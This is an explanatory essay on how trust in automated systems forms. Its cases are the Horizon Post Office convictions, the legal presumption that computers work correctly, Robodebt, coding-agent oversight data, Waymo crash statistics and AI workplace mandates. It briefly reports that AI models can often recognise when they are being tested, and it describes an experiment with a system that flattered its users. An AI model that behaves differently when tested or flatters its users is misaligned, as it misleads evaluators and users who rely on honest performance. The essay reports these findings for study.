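Self-employed *subpostmasters* run most British post offices under contract, often alongside a shop. Around 2000 the Post Office made them keep their accounts on Horizon, a computer system from Fujitsu. Fraser, the High Court judge who later examined the system, describes in *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019) how each branch balanced its accounts every four or five weeks. Suppose a branch starts with £10,000 in cash, takes in £30,000 and pays out £28,000. Horizon shows a balance of £12,000. If the subpostmaster counts only £11,000, she has a shortfall of £1,000.

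A shortfall can come from theft, a miscounted bundle of notes or a software error. The Post Office blamed shortfalls on carelessness, fault or crime by the subpostmasters and held them responsible. Many paid the difference from their savings. Others signed accounts they knew were wrong so they could keep trading, which exposed them to a charge of false accounting.

In 2015, a branch serving Dalmellington in Scotland recorded a delivery of £8,000 in cash. The screen froze, the user kept pressing Enter, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times, so its records showed £24,000 more than the branch had received. In *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (Fraser, 2019), the judge dates the effects of this fault from 2010 to 2015.

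Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, published the first volume of his public inquiry's report in July 2025. He found that courts had convicted about 1,000 people, and he did not rule out a connection between Horizon and 13 suicides, according to The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers*. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* reports that only 50 to 60 of those prosecuted avoided conviction and that about 236 people went to prison. The Post Office brought most of the cases itself, because it could prosecute without the police or the Crown Prosecution Service.

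### How the law treated computer evidence

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors in England and Wales who wanted to rely on a computer's records to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the records. In 1995 the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, asked prosecuting bodies about changing this rule. Computer Weekly's *Court rule that fuelled Post Office’s prosecution rampage* quotes the Post Office's reply that the rule was "somewhat onerous" and that courts should presume a machine to be in working order.

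Since Parliament repealed section 69, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that a defendant can rebut this presumption by showing that the software may have malfunctioned. The prosecution then has to prove that it was working.

To show that Horizon was faulty, a subpostmaster needed its error records and detailed transaction data, which the Post Office and Fujitsu controlled. Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* reports that the Post Office knew of faults no subpostmaster could have noticed, but did not disclose them to the people it prosecuted. Asking a judge to order disclosure might not have worked either, because judges often refuse such requests about computer evidence, according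 to the Institute of Advanced Legal Studies' *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020).

The barrister Paul Marshall, cited in Solicitors Journal, argues that the Law Commission wrongly assumed that users cause most computer errors and can see most of them. Both assumptions may hold for a mistyped price, but not when a program fails to pass one till's transactions to the next, as happened with a fault that Fraser thought had affected branches from 2000 to 2010.

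The presumption also has a statistical problem, even when the system is very reliable. Suppose 10,000 branches balance their accounts 12 times a year, and the software gets 99.95 per cent of the 120,000 balances right. If every error creates a false shortfall, there will be 60 a year. By Computer Weekly's count, courts convicted an average of six subpostmasters or staff a year before Horizon. If six people a year really steal, the software causes 60 of the 66 shortfalls, or 91 per cent. The error rate in this example is not an estimate of Horizon's, but the example shows why "the computer usually works" is a poor argument in court, since prosecutors bring only cases with a shortfall and the errors are concentrated in those cases.

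The Post Office's own prosecutions produced more than 700 convictions between 2000 and 2015, or nearly 50 a year. Managers could have believed that convictions increased because Horizon was exposing thefts that paper accounts had hidden, but faulty software would also produce an increase. They could have tested both explanations by having someone independent examine a sample of shortfalls.

### How the faults came out in court

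The magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven subpostmasters in 2009. The Post Office later brought in the forensic investigation firm Second Sight, but dismissed it in 2015. The Post Office then spent more than £100 million fighting a claim by 555 subpostmasters, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*.

In December 2019 the subpostmasters won. Their barristers, Green, Donnelly and colleagues (2020), conclude from the ruling in *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* that parties need a realistic case supported by careful evidence. The judge, Fraser, compared the Post Office's position to maintaining that the earth is flat, in a passage that Marshall (2020) quotes in *Denialism*.

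Fraser listed 29 bugs, errors and defects, and found that 22 of them affected branch accounts and bore on whether Horizon could cause shortfalls. Much of the evidence came from Fujitsu's logs of known errors and reported incidents. Fujitsu staff had recorded many of the faults when they happened, but the subpostmasters had no access to those records.

Courts then began to overturn convictions, and in 2024 Parliament passed an act to quash most of the rest. The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026) reports a parliamentary committee's count of 611 convictions quashed under the act. By the end of January 2026, three compensation schemes had paid out about £1.44 billion, but 2,434 people had yet to receive full redress. The committee criticised the lack of an independent appeal. Fujitsu had accepted a moral obligation to contribute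 to these costs but had paid nothing.

Williams found that senior people at the Post Office knew the original version of Horizon could make errors, but he left the wider question of blame to a later volume. Police have interviewed 13 of 53 people of interest, according to Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation*. The police aim to send files to prosecutors by early 2028, but say this could take up to five years longer unless they have twice as many investigators.

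### Robodebt

Australia pays unemployment and student benefits by the fortnight, and the amount depends on what a person earned in that fortnight. The tax office's income figures usually covered a whole year. From 2015, and on a large scale from 2016, a government scheme that critics named Robodebt compared those figures with the earnings people had reported for each fortnight. If the two didn't seem to match, the scheme could divide the yearly income by 26 and treat the result as what the person had earned every fortnight.

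For example, a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and then loses her job. For the other 13 fortnights she correctly reports no income and receives A$500 each time. Her yearly income is A$26,000, so averaging gives A$1,000 a fortnight. If that is too much to qualify for the benefit, the system calculates that she must repay 13 × A$500, or A$6,500, when she owes nothing. Averaging works for people with a steady income, but many people claim benefits because their income has stopped or keeps changing.

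Officials could previously ask employers for payroll records before claiming a debt. Under Robodebt, recipients had to explain the mismatch, often with payslips from several years earlier. If they couldn't, or never saw the letter, the system used the average instead. The government then collected the money from later benefits or tax refunds, or through private debt collectors.

A Royal Commission under the former judge Catherine Holmes reported in July 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the law did not allow averaging of this kind, but the proposal to cabinet left this advice out. From 2017, members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal these rulings to the tribunal's higher level, which published its decisions, so few other recipients heard of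 them. The commission also found that officials had misled the Ombudsman during a 2017 investigation. Ministers and officials later used the Ombudsman's report to defend the scheme.

The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, shortly before it conceded a test case in the Federal Court. In 2021 that court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The government agreed to refund or cancel the debts, and in 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

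Unlike Horizon, Robodebt went wrong without a malfunction. The computer did the division correctly, but nobody had justified inferring a fortnightly income from a yearly average. A certificate that the computer was operating properly, as section 69 used to require, would have been true but wouldn't have helped anyone.

### How confidence grew as information got worse

An institution that presumes a system is right has to explain complaints some other way, and the user is the obvious person to blame. Many subpostmasters remember the Horizon helpline telling them that nobody else had the same problem. A thief would also have denied taking the money, so staff who assumed theft learned nothing from an honest subpostmaster's denial.

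The errors then disappeared from the record, so they could not lower anyone's estimate of the system's reliability. When a subpostmaster paid £1,000 that she did not owe, the Post Office recorded a shortfall made good. When a student repaid a false debt, the Australian government recorded the payment as money recovered. Some subpostmasters pleaded guilty to false accounting in the hope of avoiding a theft charge and prison, and their pleas looked like further proof that Horizon had caught dishonest people.

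Suppose a system makes 100 serious errors in a year, but only 20 users complain. Staff blame the user in 19 cases and log one software fault. The next year the system makes 200 errors, but only 10 users complain because people have seen what happens to those who do. If staff respond as before, they will log about one fault every two years, so the system will look twice as reliable in their records even though its errors have doubled.

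Nobody outside the institution could easily correct this record. Similar unexplained shortfalls at 50 branches are much stronger evidence against the software than a shortfall at one, but each subpostmaster could see only her own branch. Welfare recipients likewise saw only their own letters. The Post Office, Fujitsu and the Australian government could have compared cases, but the burden of proof gave them little reason to. Group lawsuits helped in both countries because they let people pool what they knew.

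Each conviction or repayment also made it harder for the Post Office to admit a fault, because it would have had to reopen all the earlier cases. This may explain its conduct better than sincere belief does. City AM reports Williams's finding that managers at the Post Office and Fujitsu "maintained a fiction" that Horizon's data was accurate. An institution's official confidence can therefore keep growing even when some of its staff know it is unjustified.

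### When a presumption of correctness is defensible

Courts need some presumption of this kind. They see text messages, medical records and vehicle licensing printouts every day, and nobody disputes most of them. The justice minister Baroness Levitt accepted in Parliament in February 2026 that the presumption can be an enormous obstacle for defendants, but she warned that requiring proof for all computer evidence could bring the criminal courts to a standstill (Hansard, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026).

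A stricter rule might not have saved the subpostmasters either. In the same debate, Lord Beamish, who has campaigned for them, described the case of a Northumberland postmistress prosecuted in 1998, when section 69 was still in force. She received the letter overturning her conviction only in February 2026, according to Hansard. Some subpostmasters were also convicted in the 1990s after using Capture, an earlier accounting program. The first of those cases has reached the Court of Appeal, and Hansard records that Beamish complained in March that the Post Office was opposing it.

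The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* blames the Horizon convictions on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and says that no change to the presumption could stop a party from misleading a court. This is partly right, but a prosecutor who benefits from a presumption can win by keeping quiet about an error log. A prosecutor who has to prove that the system works must call a witness, whom the defence can question about the log.

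A defensible presumption would therefore start with disclosure. Anyone who relies on a system's output against another person should disclose its known faults, similar complaints and recent software changes without waiting for a request, because a defendant who has never seen the error log can't ask for a particular entry in it.

The burden of proof should then shift on fairly modest evidence, such as a logged fault that could have produced the same result, similar complaints from other branches, or a bank statement that contradicts the system. Requiring the defendant to prove an actual malfunction would defeat the purpose. The presumption should also be weaker when a conviction depends mainly on the system. Levitt suggested that this limit might make reform workable.

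The Ministry of Justice proposed to limit reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, and to exclude evidence that a device merely records, such as photographs and texts. It put breathalyser readings in the second group, even though a breathalyser calculates its result. A better reason to treat breathalysers differently is that technicians can test them against samples with a known alcohol content, so they can have a track record that does not depend on drivers' complaints.

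People also need to be able to appeal to someone independent of the institution, and the institution has to publish the results and correct similar cases. Robodebt's victims could appeal, and some won, but the department went on averaging other people's incomes. The Royal Commission recommended that Australian agencies explain their automated decisions in plain language, let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms, and give people a clear way to seek review. Expert examination matters most for a scheme like Robodebt, where the method itself was wrong and no error log would have shown it.

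Britain has not yet adopted a full set of safeguards like these. In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed abolishing the presumption. Her amendment, recorded in Hansard, would have let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. Most routine texts and printouts would have been admitted without argument, which largely answered the worry that courts would come to a standstill. Lord Arbuthnot added that France and Germany are stricter about digital evidence and that their criminal courts still function.

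Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment in favour of changes to court rules. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, approved a draft for ministers to discuss with the peers who had taken part in the debate, according to its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026). Its *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) describes the aim as encouraging compliance with existing conditions for admitting evidence. Arbuthnot had already pointed out that changing the rules would leave the presumption in place. Baroness Kidron had asked how defendants could challenge a system they cannot inspect. Better compliance with existing conditions will help defendants only if it also gets them the error logs.

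## How trust in AI systems grows with use

Subpostmasters had to use Horizon, but people who work with an AI coding agent can usually decide how closely to check it. An *agent* is an AI system that can take actions, such as running code or sending messages. Some of the best evidence on whether trust in AI grows from below is how much users check their agents and how that changes with experience.

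### What users of a coding agent do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined usage records from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, users have to approve each action before the agent takes it, but they can change a setting to approve all actions automatically. Among accounts opened after 19 September 2025, users with fewer than 50 previous sessions approved everything automatically about 20 per cent of the time. By 750 sessions, the share had passed 40 per cent.

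More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with about 10 sessions (a turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping). Anthropic thinks that users change how they supervise as they gain experience. Beginners inspect each action in advance and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Because automatic approval spread gradually, Anthropic interprets it as "a steady accumulation of trust".

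Switching off the prompts shows trust only if people do it because they expect the system to do good work, and the figures don't show why people stopped checking.

Some of the rise may occur because users who approve actions automatically are more likely to keep using the system. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 new users approve everything automatically from the first day and the other 800 never do. If 60 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second continue to 750 sessions, 120 automatic approvers and 160 others remain. The share of automatic approvers has risen from 20 to 43 per cent, although nobody has changed their behaviour. The experienced users in the study were unusual, since anyone who reached 750 sessions before Anthropic published it in February had averaged about five a day.

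Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later study of about 400,000 sessions, gives some reason to suspect that frustrated users leave. When a session ran into trouble, people who seemed to be novices at the task gave up without producing any code 19 per cent of the time, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for everyone else. Users who often give up on sessions may well stop using the product.

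People may also turn on automatic approval to save time, even if their opinion of the agent hasn't improved. Suppose checking takes a user five minutes a session and catches every mistake, and an uncaught mistake takes an hour to repair. Automatic approval then saves her time if mistakes occur in fewer than one session in 12. If she starts keeping backups, which cut the repair to 20 minutes, it saves her time if mistakes occur in fewer than one session in four.

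Others may be tired of the prompts. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reports alongside Anthropic's findings that users approve 93 per cent of the agent's requests, and someone who has clicked "yes" hundreds of times may stop reading them. Anthropic takes the rise in interruptions as a sign that experienced users are still watching. The rise is only modest evidence against fatigue, because users who have switched off the prompts can no longer refuse permission and have to interrupt instead. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with mistakes. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, 32 per cent were to correct the agent or supply missing technical context, and 17 per cent were because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. If the same shares hold for experienced users, they step in to correct or inform the agent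 in about 3 per cent of turns.

Anthropic was also studying its own product, and it benefits if people give Claude Code more work. It cites the findings to argue against rules that would require people to approve every action. Outsiders cannot check the records. But approvals and interruptions are fairly easy to count, whereas some other figures in the study depend on Claude's judgment of what users were doing.

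Trust probably explains part of the rise, though measuring how much would require following the same people over time. The best sign that this trust was justified comes from Anthropic's own staff, who are not typical users. Between August and December 2025, their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

Any trust users have is limited to certain decisions. In the later study, people made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it.

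### More use without more trust

Among Americans in general, use of AI has grown much faster than trust in it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,397 adults in March and found that 51 per cent had used AI to research a topic they were curious about, up from 37 per cent in April 2025. Only 21 per cent thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time, a share that had hardly changed. In February, YouGov (2026) found that 63 per cent had used AI, while 58 per cent had little or no trust in it.

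People can use a source they don't trust. For example, a student might ask a chatbot about the causes of a war just to find articles worth reading.

The poll does not rule out an effect of use on trust, however. The new users made up about 14 per cent of adults. If using AI had led one in four of them to start trusting it most of the time, the national figure would have risen by about 3.5 points, close to the poll's margin of error of 3.3. Other events may also have lowered trust in the meantime. Over the same period, the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 to 55 per cent.

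Broadly, the generations that use AI more also trust it more:

| Generation (birth years) | Have used AI for research | Have never used AI tools | Trust AI information most or almost all of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gen Z (1997–2008) | 63% | 16% | 26% |
| Millennials (1981–1996) | 52% | 21% | 25% |
| Gen X (1965–1980) | 57% | 22% | 21% |
| Baby boomers (1946–1964) | 41% | 39% | 15% |
| Silent generation (1928–1945) | 18% | 54% | 6% |

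This is what we would expect if use led to trust, but trust may equally lead people to use AI, and age may affect both.

Few people would want AI alone to read their medical scans, even if it were proven more accurate than a human. When Quinnipiac University asked people to suppose this, 3 per cent chose the AI alone, 14 per cent chose a human alone, and 81 per cent wanted both. One of the university's computer scientists took this as a lack of trust. Wanting both can also be sensible, because a less accurate second opinion helps to identify doubtful cases, as the junior doctor's did with the moles.

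### Trust that people bring to a new system

Some people would give AI authority in matters where they have never seen it work. In *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority*, Milella and Cabitza (2026) surveyed 610 people in Italy, most of them under 26, between November 2022 and January 2024. For one question, respondents imagined that they were innocent but accused of a crime, and chose between judges, juries and an AI that calculates the probability of guilt. Other questions were about job interviews and mortgages. People who generally trusted automated systems were more willing to let AI judge them in some of these cases.

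Hardly any of the respondents can have had an AI decide a criminal case against them, so their answers must have come from something other than that experience. Perhaps a driver whose satellite navigation works well thinks better of machines in general. This trust would come from experience, but with a different kind of system, so it would fail Lange's test for deference, which requires reliability in the domain in question. The survey did not measure how much respondents had used AI, so it cannot confirm this explanation. The correlations were also weak, at 0.26 or less. General respect for authority does not seem to be the explanation, because people with more of it were, if anything, slightly less willing to have AI judge a criminal case.

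*A race to belief* (Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas, 2025) measures whether people prefer guidance from an AI chatbot or a person, although its title suggests a study of how trust grows with evidence. It gave 102 Colombian students 30 imagined situations and asked which source they would rather use in each. The students preferred AI for factual questions and people for social ones. The study used a *drift-diffusion model* to explain these choices. The model treats a decision as a running total of evidence, which starts between two limits, one for each option, and moves unevenly until it reaches one of them. The total's average speed and direction are called the *drift rate*.

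The students started almost exactly midway between AI and people (0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1). They drifted towards AI for factual questions, at a rate of −1.26, and towards people for social questions, at a rate of 0.70. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas conclude that the preference came from how fast evidence built up, not from an initial bias.

In this model, evidence builds up over the seconds it takes to make one choice. The students never learned whether any advice was good, so the study cannot show how trust responds to a record of good or bad advice. They must have drawn on what they already believed about chatbots and people. Those beliefs could produce a fast drift whether they came from years of use or from prejudice.

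### What driverless cars add

Driverless cars have a long public record, and their failures are harder to overlook than a chatbot's. By the end of June 2026, cars run by Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, had covered about 271 million miles without a human driver in five American cities. Waymo estimates that they had 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 95 per cent, which implies about 3 such crashes instead of 58.

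Waymo had to estimate how human drivers would have done. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, it adjusts the human figures for injury crashes by 32 per cent to account for unreported ones. With this correction, Waymo's cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Without it, the reduction would be about three-quarters.

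The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the research institute of American car insurers, has also made an independent comparison. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. According to Carrier Management (2026), Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, and human drivers would have had about 200. Chance could easily move a count of 64 up or down by 16, but not to 200.

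The result varied between cities. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports crash rates 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. For a passenger in San Francisco, that city's figure is more relevant than the average.

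A system's safety record also depends on what counts as a failure. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) notes that Waymo reported 797 crashes to the federal government in six months, under a rule that covers any physical contact with a vehicle, person or object. Human drivers don't report every scraped bumper, so comparing their reported crashes with Waymo's would make the cars look far more dangerous than they are. The institute's researchers had to read descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' vehicles, and judged only 22 per cent serious enough to compare. They say this method cannot continue as fleets grow.

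The record also has gaps. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that the cars did not use freeways during the study and that they often drive empty, so fewer people are in them to be hurt. Infobae reports the objection that the study compares new cars with expensive sensors to an average that includes old cars, so it may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. This objection matters more to car designers than to passengers, who only need to know how safe the ride is.

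The record also doesn't show much about deaths yet. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so they would have about three in the distance Waymo's cars have covered. By the rule of three, even no fatal crashes over that distance would be barely enough to conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that the cars were no worse than American drivers.

Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) calls the institute's result a milestone for earning public trust. Passengers already pay for more than 500,000 Waymo rides a week, so many people accept the risk. It is harder to tell whether riding makes them trust the cars more. People who fear the cars rarely book them, so riders would probably be more trusting than non-riders even if the rides had changed nobody's mind. Officials in some large cities remain reluctant to admit Waymo, but they cite traffic disruption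 and lost jobs, which are concerns that a good safety record can't resolve.

The institute's data come from 2021 to 2024, so they reflect older software than passengers use today. But a large fleet can build a record for new software within months. Waymo's cars drove another 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026, as many as the whole study covered.

### Where an AI system's record misleads

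A single user of a chatbot or coding agent collects evidence much more slowly. It takes 3,000 tasks without a failure to show that an agent's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Someone who gives the agent 20 tasks a day needs 150 days to reach that number, and by then the developer may well have replaced the model.

METR's figures on *time horizons* give an idea of how fast models change. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In November 2026, METR reported that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. Public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. It has also been hard to keep the tests difficult enough, and in January *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had already reported that METR's tasks included relatively few that the latest models could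 not do.

A new model from the same developer is usually more capable, so users may reasonably carry over some of their trust. But a model that is better on average can still be worse at a particular task, and developers' own tests cannot fully replace experience with it, partly because models can often recognise a test. In Claude Code, the longest 0.1 per cent of turns went from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, rising smoothly across new releases. Anthropic suggests that growing trust was one cause. If so, users seem to have carried that trust from one model to the next, although the published weekly averages could hide a few days of caution after each release.

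An AI system's errors can also be hard for users to see. In Anthropic's later study, people with at least an intermediate grasp of the task achieved at least partial success in 91 to 92 per cent of sessions, but only 28 to 33 per cent of sessions both succeeded fully and produced firm evidence of it, such as a passing test. Tests can also miss problems, since a program can pass every test and still be hard to maintain. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when it is scored automatically.

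Frequent use may make people more confident without making them better at noticing errors. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a survey of 5,154 adults in the summer of 2026. Daily users judged 49 per cent of statements about AI correctly, compared with 48 per cent for all respondents, although 82 per cent of daily users said they understood the basics of AI.

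Finally, people may take success on easy tasks as evidence about hard ones. Suppose a model has a time horizon of 27 hours and is equally likely to make a fatal mistake at any point in a task. Its chance of success then falls with the length of the task as follows.

| Time a skilled human would need | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 99.4% |
| 1 hour | 97% |
| 8 hours | 81% |
| 27 hours | 50% |
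| 54 hours | 25% |

Someone who has seen an AI complete 100 quarter-hour tasks would estimate its chance of completing another at 99 per cent. That is about right for the next short task, but far too high for one that would take a person a week. In practice, success doesn't fall so neatly with task length, because some short tasks are hard for AI. METR does not estimate the task length at which success falls below 99 per cent, because measuring it accurately would require many more tasks.

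People also tend to supervise hard tasks less. When Anthropic examined actions by agents its customers had built, it found signs of human involvement in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but 67 per cent on highly complex ones. Approving every step is less practical when a task has hundreds of them, and experienced users may take on more of the complex work.

Software designed to correct misplaced trust can also misjudge how trustworthy a system is. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that compares how much a user trusts it with an estimate of how trustworthy it is. After 15 sessions on hiring, finance and law, they found that the estimate started from a general benchmark score instead of evidence about the task. A user can avoid this by keeping separate records of how an agent performs on different kinds of task, and by trying it on a few long tasks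 where failure would do little harm before relying on it for one that matters.

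## What mandates and regulation can do for trust in AI

People don't always get to form their own view of an AI system at their own pace. An employer can change what they do by ordering them to use it, an official body can influence what they believe by certifying it, and a government can influence what developers build by punishing those whose systems are unsafe.

### Orders to use AI

About a third of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a week in August 2026, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*. Some employers want more and have set minimum levels of use.

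The people who give such orders may trust AI more than the people who receive them. WalkMe's *The State of Digital Adoption 2026* (2026) covers 1,700 senior leaders and 2,050 office workers at large organisations. In it, 61 per cent of executives trusted AI for complex work, but only 9 per cent of workers trusted it enough to use it for high-impact work. These aren't quite the same thing, because complex work isn't always high-impact, but WalkMe's press release, *Enterprises Lose 51 Workdays Per Employee to Technology Friction Annually* (2026), uses the phrase "complex, business-critical decisions" for both figures. WalkMe, which belongs to the software company SAP, sells software that helps employees use other software, so it benefits when executives worry about this gap.

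The wording probably doesn't explain all 52 points. The executives were responsible for technology strategy, so many had presumably chosen the tools, and they may see fewer of the mistakes that workers have to correct.

The survey does not show a revolt, however. *White-collar workers are quietly rebelling against AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) ran in Fortune under a headline claiming that 80 per cent of workers refuse orders to use AI. In WalkMe's figures, 54 per cent of workers had done a task by hand instead of using AI at least once in the past 30 days, and another 33 per cent hadn't used AI at all. WalkMe's report describes the 33 per cent as "not resisting".

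Gallup surveyed 23,717 American employees about AI in February 2026. Kemp's *AI in the Workplace* reports that among those who had AI tools at work but never used them, 46 per cent preferred to keep working as they did, 43 per cent had ethical objections, and 39 per cent did not believe AI could help with their work. Requiring employees to use AI can't resolve their ethical objections, but it might change the belief that AI is no help, because they would find out what the tools can do. It may also confirm that belief, since about a quarter of these non-users had already tried AI at work and found it unhelpful, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why some workers are embracing AI while others won't use it*.

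Encouraging employees to use AI may work as well as ordering them to. In Kemp's figures, 78 per cent of employees who strongly agreed that their manager supported AI use were frequent users, compared with 44 per cent of the rest. But managers may also be more supportive of AI where it suits the work.

### A quota and a forced trial

*When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies a mandate to use AI at a large Chinese maker of medical devices. In March 2025 the company gave its roughly 5,000 non-production employees an AI assistant that could search its internal documents. Only 15 per cent tried it in the first month. The company then required everyone to send it 200 queries a month. Employees who missed the target got a warning the first time and a fine of about 2 per cent of an average month's pay after that. By the end of June, 59 per cent had tried the assistant.

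Many did just enough to comply. In 95 per cent of the months in which an employee used the assistant, he or she sent no more than 220 queries, and in 12 per cent exactly 200. Gong and colleagues found that 31 per cent of the queries either repeated an earlier one word for word or had nothing to do with work. Employees also sent more than twice as many queries a day at the end of the month as in the first half. Someone who pastes in the same question 20 times to avoid a fine is using AI without trusting it or learning whether to trust it.

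In July the company halved the target to 100. Its branches made the change at different times, and 15 did not make it that year, so Gong and colleagues could compare employees under the two targets. The lower target reduced use by about 29 queries per employee a month, of which 26 were repeated or off-task. Useful queries hardly changed, so the upper half of the quota had produced mostly busywork. Monthly sales rose by 7 per cent among the sales staff, although these figures came from only eight branches. The study measured use, not trust, so it does not show what the employees who asked real questions came to think of the answers.

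A different kind of order had a more lasting effect, as Cao, Hu and colleagues describe in *How Forced Intervention Facilitates AI Adoption*. In 2019 a Chinese online education company had a tool that chose a teacher for each prospective student's trial lesson. Sales staff used it for only about a fifth of their bookings, and often for students who were unlikely to sign up. For three weeks, the company made 59 of them use the tool for every booking, barred 53 from using it, and let another 59 choose. Over the following month, the staff who had been required to use the tool used it for a larger share of their bookings than those who had always had a choice (by 15.8 percentage points), and used it more for promising students.

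Selective use can make a tool look worse than it is. Suppose the tool and the staff would each sign up 20 per cent of promising students and 10 per cent of unpromising ones. If the staff keep the promising students and leave the rest to the tool, their sign-up rate will be twice the tool's, even though the two are equally effective. Using the tool for every student removes this distortion.

In CUHK Business School's *Can force adoption solve AI resistance?*, Cao argues that the staff had learned something and not just formed a habit, because those whose sign-up rates rose most during the trial used the tool most afterwards. In Imperial College London's *Why business leaders should force employees to use AI*, her co-author Jiankun Sun concludes that such experience builds trust.

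Some staff probably credited the tool with a general improvement in sign-up rates. Rates rose by about 1.6 percentage points during the trial, both for staff who had to use the tool and for those who could choose, and the tool itself made no significant difference. Using it more was still reasonable, since the tool did about as well as they did and saved them work.

This order succeeded because it gave staff evidence. They tried the tool on real bookings, could soon see which students signed up, and were then free to stop using it. Their trust came from below, even though the company arranged the trial. A chatbot's mistakes are often harder to see than a lost sale, so a compulsory chatbot trial would probably teach people less.

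Employers can also create trust without meaning to. In *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* (2026), employees mostly came to rely on an AI search tool for personnel questions by using it repeatedly and checking its answers. But one employee thought colleagues trusted it too much because they assumed that anything inside the company would be correct, even though the company did not vouch for the answers. Another participant said they told users that they used AI at their own risk, and wondered how anyone could persuade them to use it on those terms.

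### Whether labels raise trust

A label or certificate could give people a reason to trust a system before they have used it, but experiments have had mixed results. *Bridging the Communication Gap* cites one in which labels increased users' trust in AI and another, by Wischnewski and colleagues, that found no evidence of an increase.

Wischnewski and colleagues explain their result with a tipping point, which other writers have interpreted in different ways. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) takes it to mean that labels work best for moderately trustworthy systems and do little at either extreme. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) takes it to mean that labels raise trust in systems below a certain level of trustworthiness and add nothing above it. On the second interpretation, labels could have their largest effect on the least trustworthy systems.

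Labels may also need time to work. Early research on online shops found that labels did not increase trust, but research years later found them highly effective. Perhaps by then shoppers had bought enough from shops with labels to know how far to trust the labels.

To calibrate trust, a label must raise it more for good systems than for bad ones. Comparing trust in one system with and without a label cannot test this, because the system is equally reliable either way.

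Some labels change impressions that have nothing to do with reliability. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, had 478 people read guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI and then judge three imagined situations involving cars. The word "trustworthy" did not significantly change those judgments, but it did lead people to think the technology would be easier to use and more benevolent. They had learned nothing about how well any car drove, so this extra trust was not calibrated.

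Warnings can lower people's trust in an AI system without much reducing its influence on them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,610 people and an AI system that tended to flatter its users. Telling people about the flattery slightly lowered their trust in the system's morals and performance, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but had little effect on how far they followed its advice. A label that only identified the system as AI did not measurably change even their opinions of it. A regulator that measures success by asking people how much they trust a system could therefore overestimate how well a warning protects them.

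### Whether compliance can produce trust

*Beyond Abstract Compliance* (Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell, 2026) argues that standards and audits alone cannot produce trust, because trust is a moral relationship that people build over time. It criticises the European Commission's "trustworthy AI" framework for treating trust as something that developers can design and auditors can measure. A developer of medical AI can meet a transparency rule with an explanation that no patient understands. People who have suffered surveillance or discrimination may have good reason to distrust a system that passes every audit.

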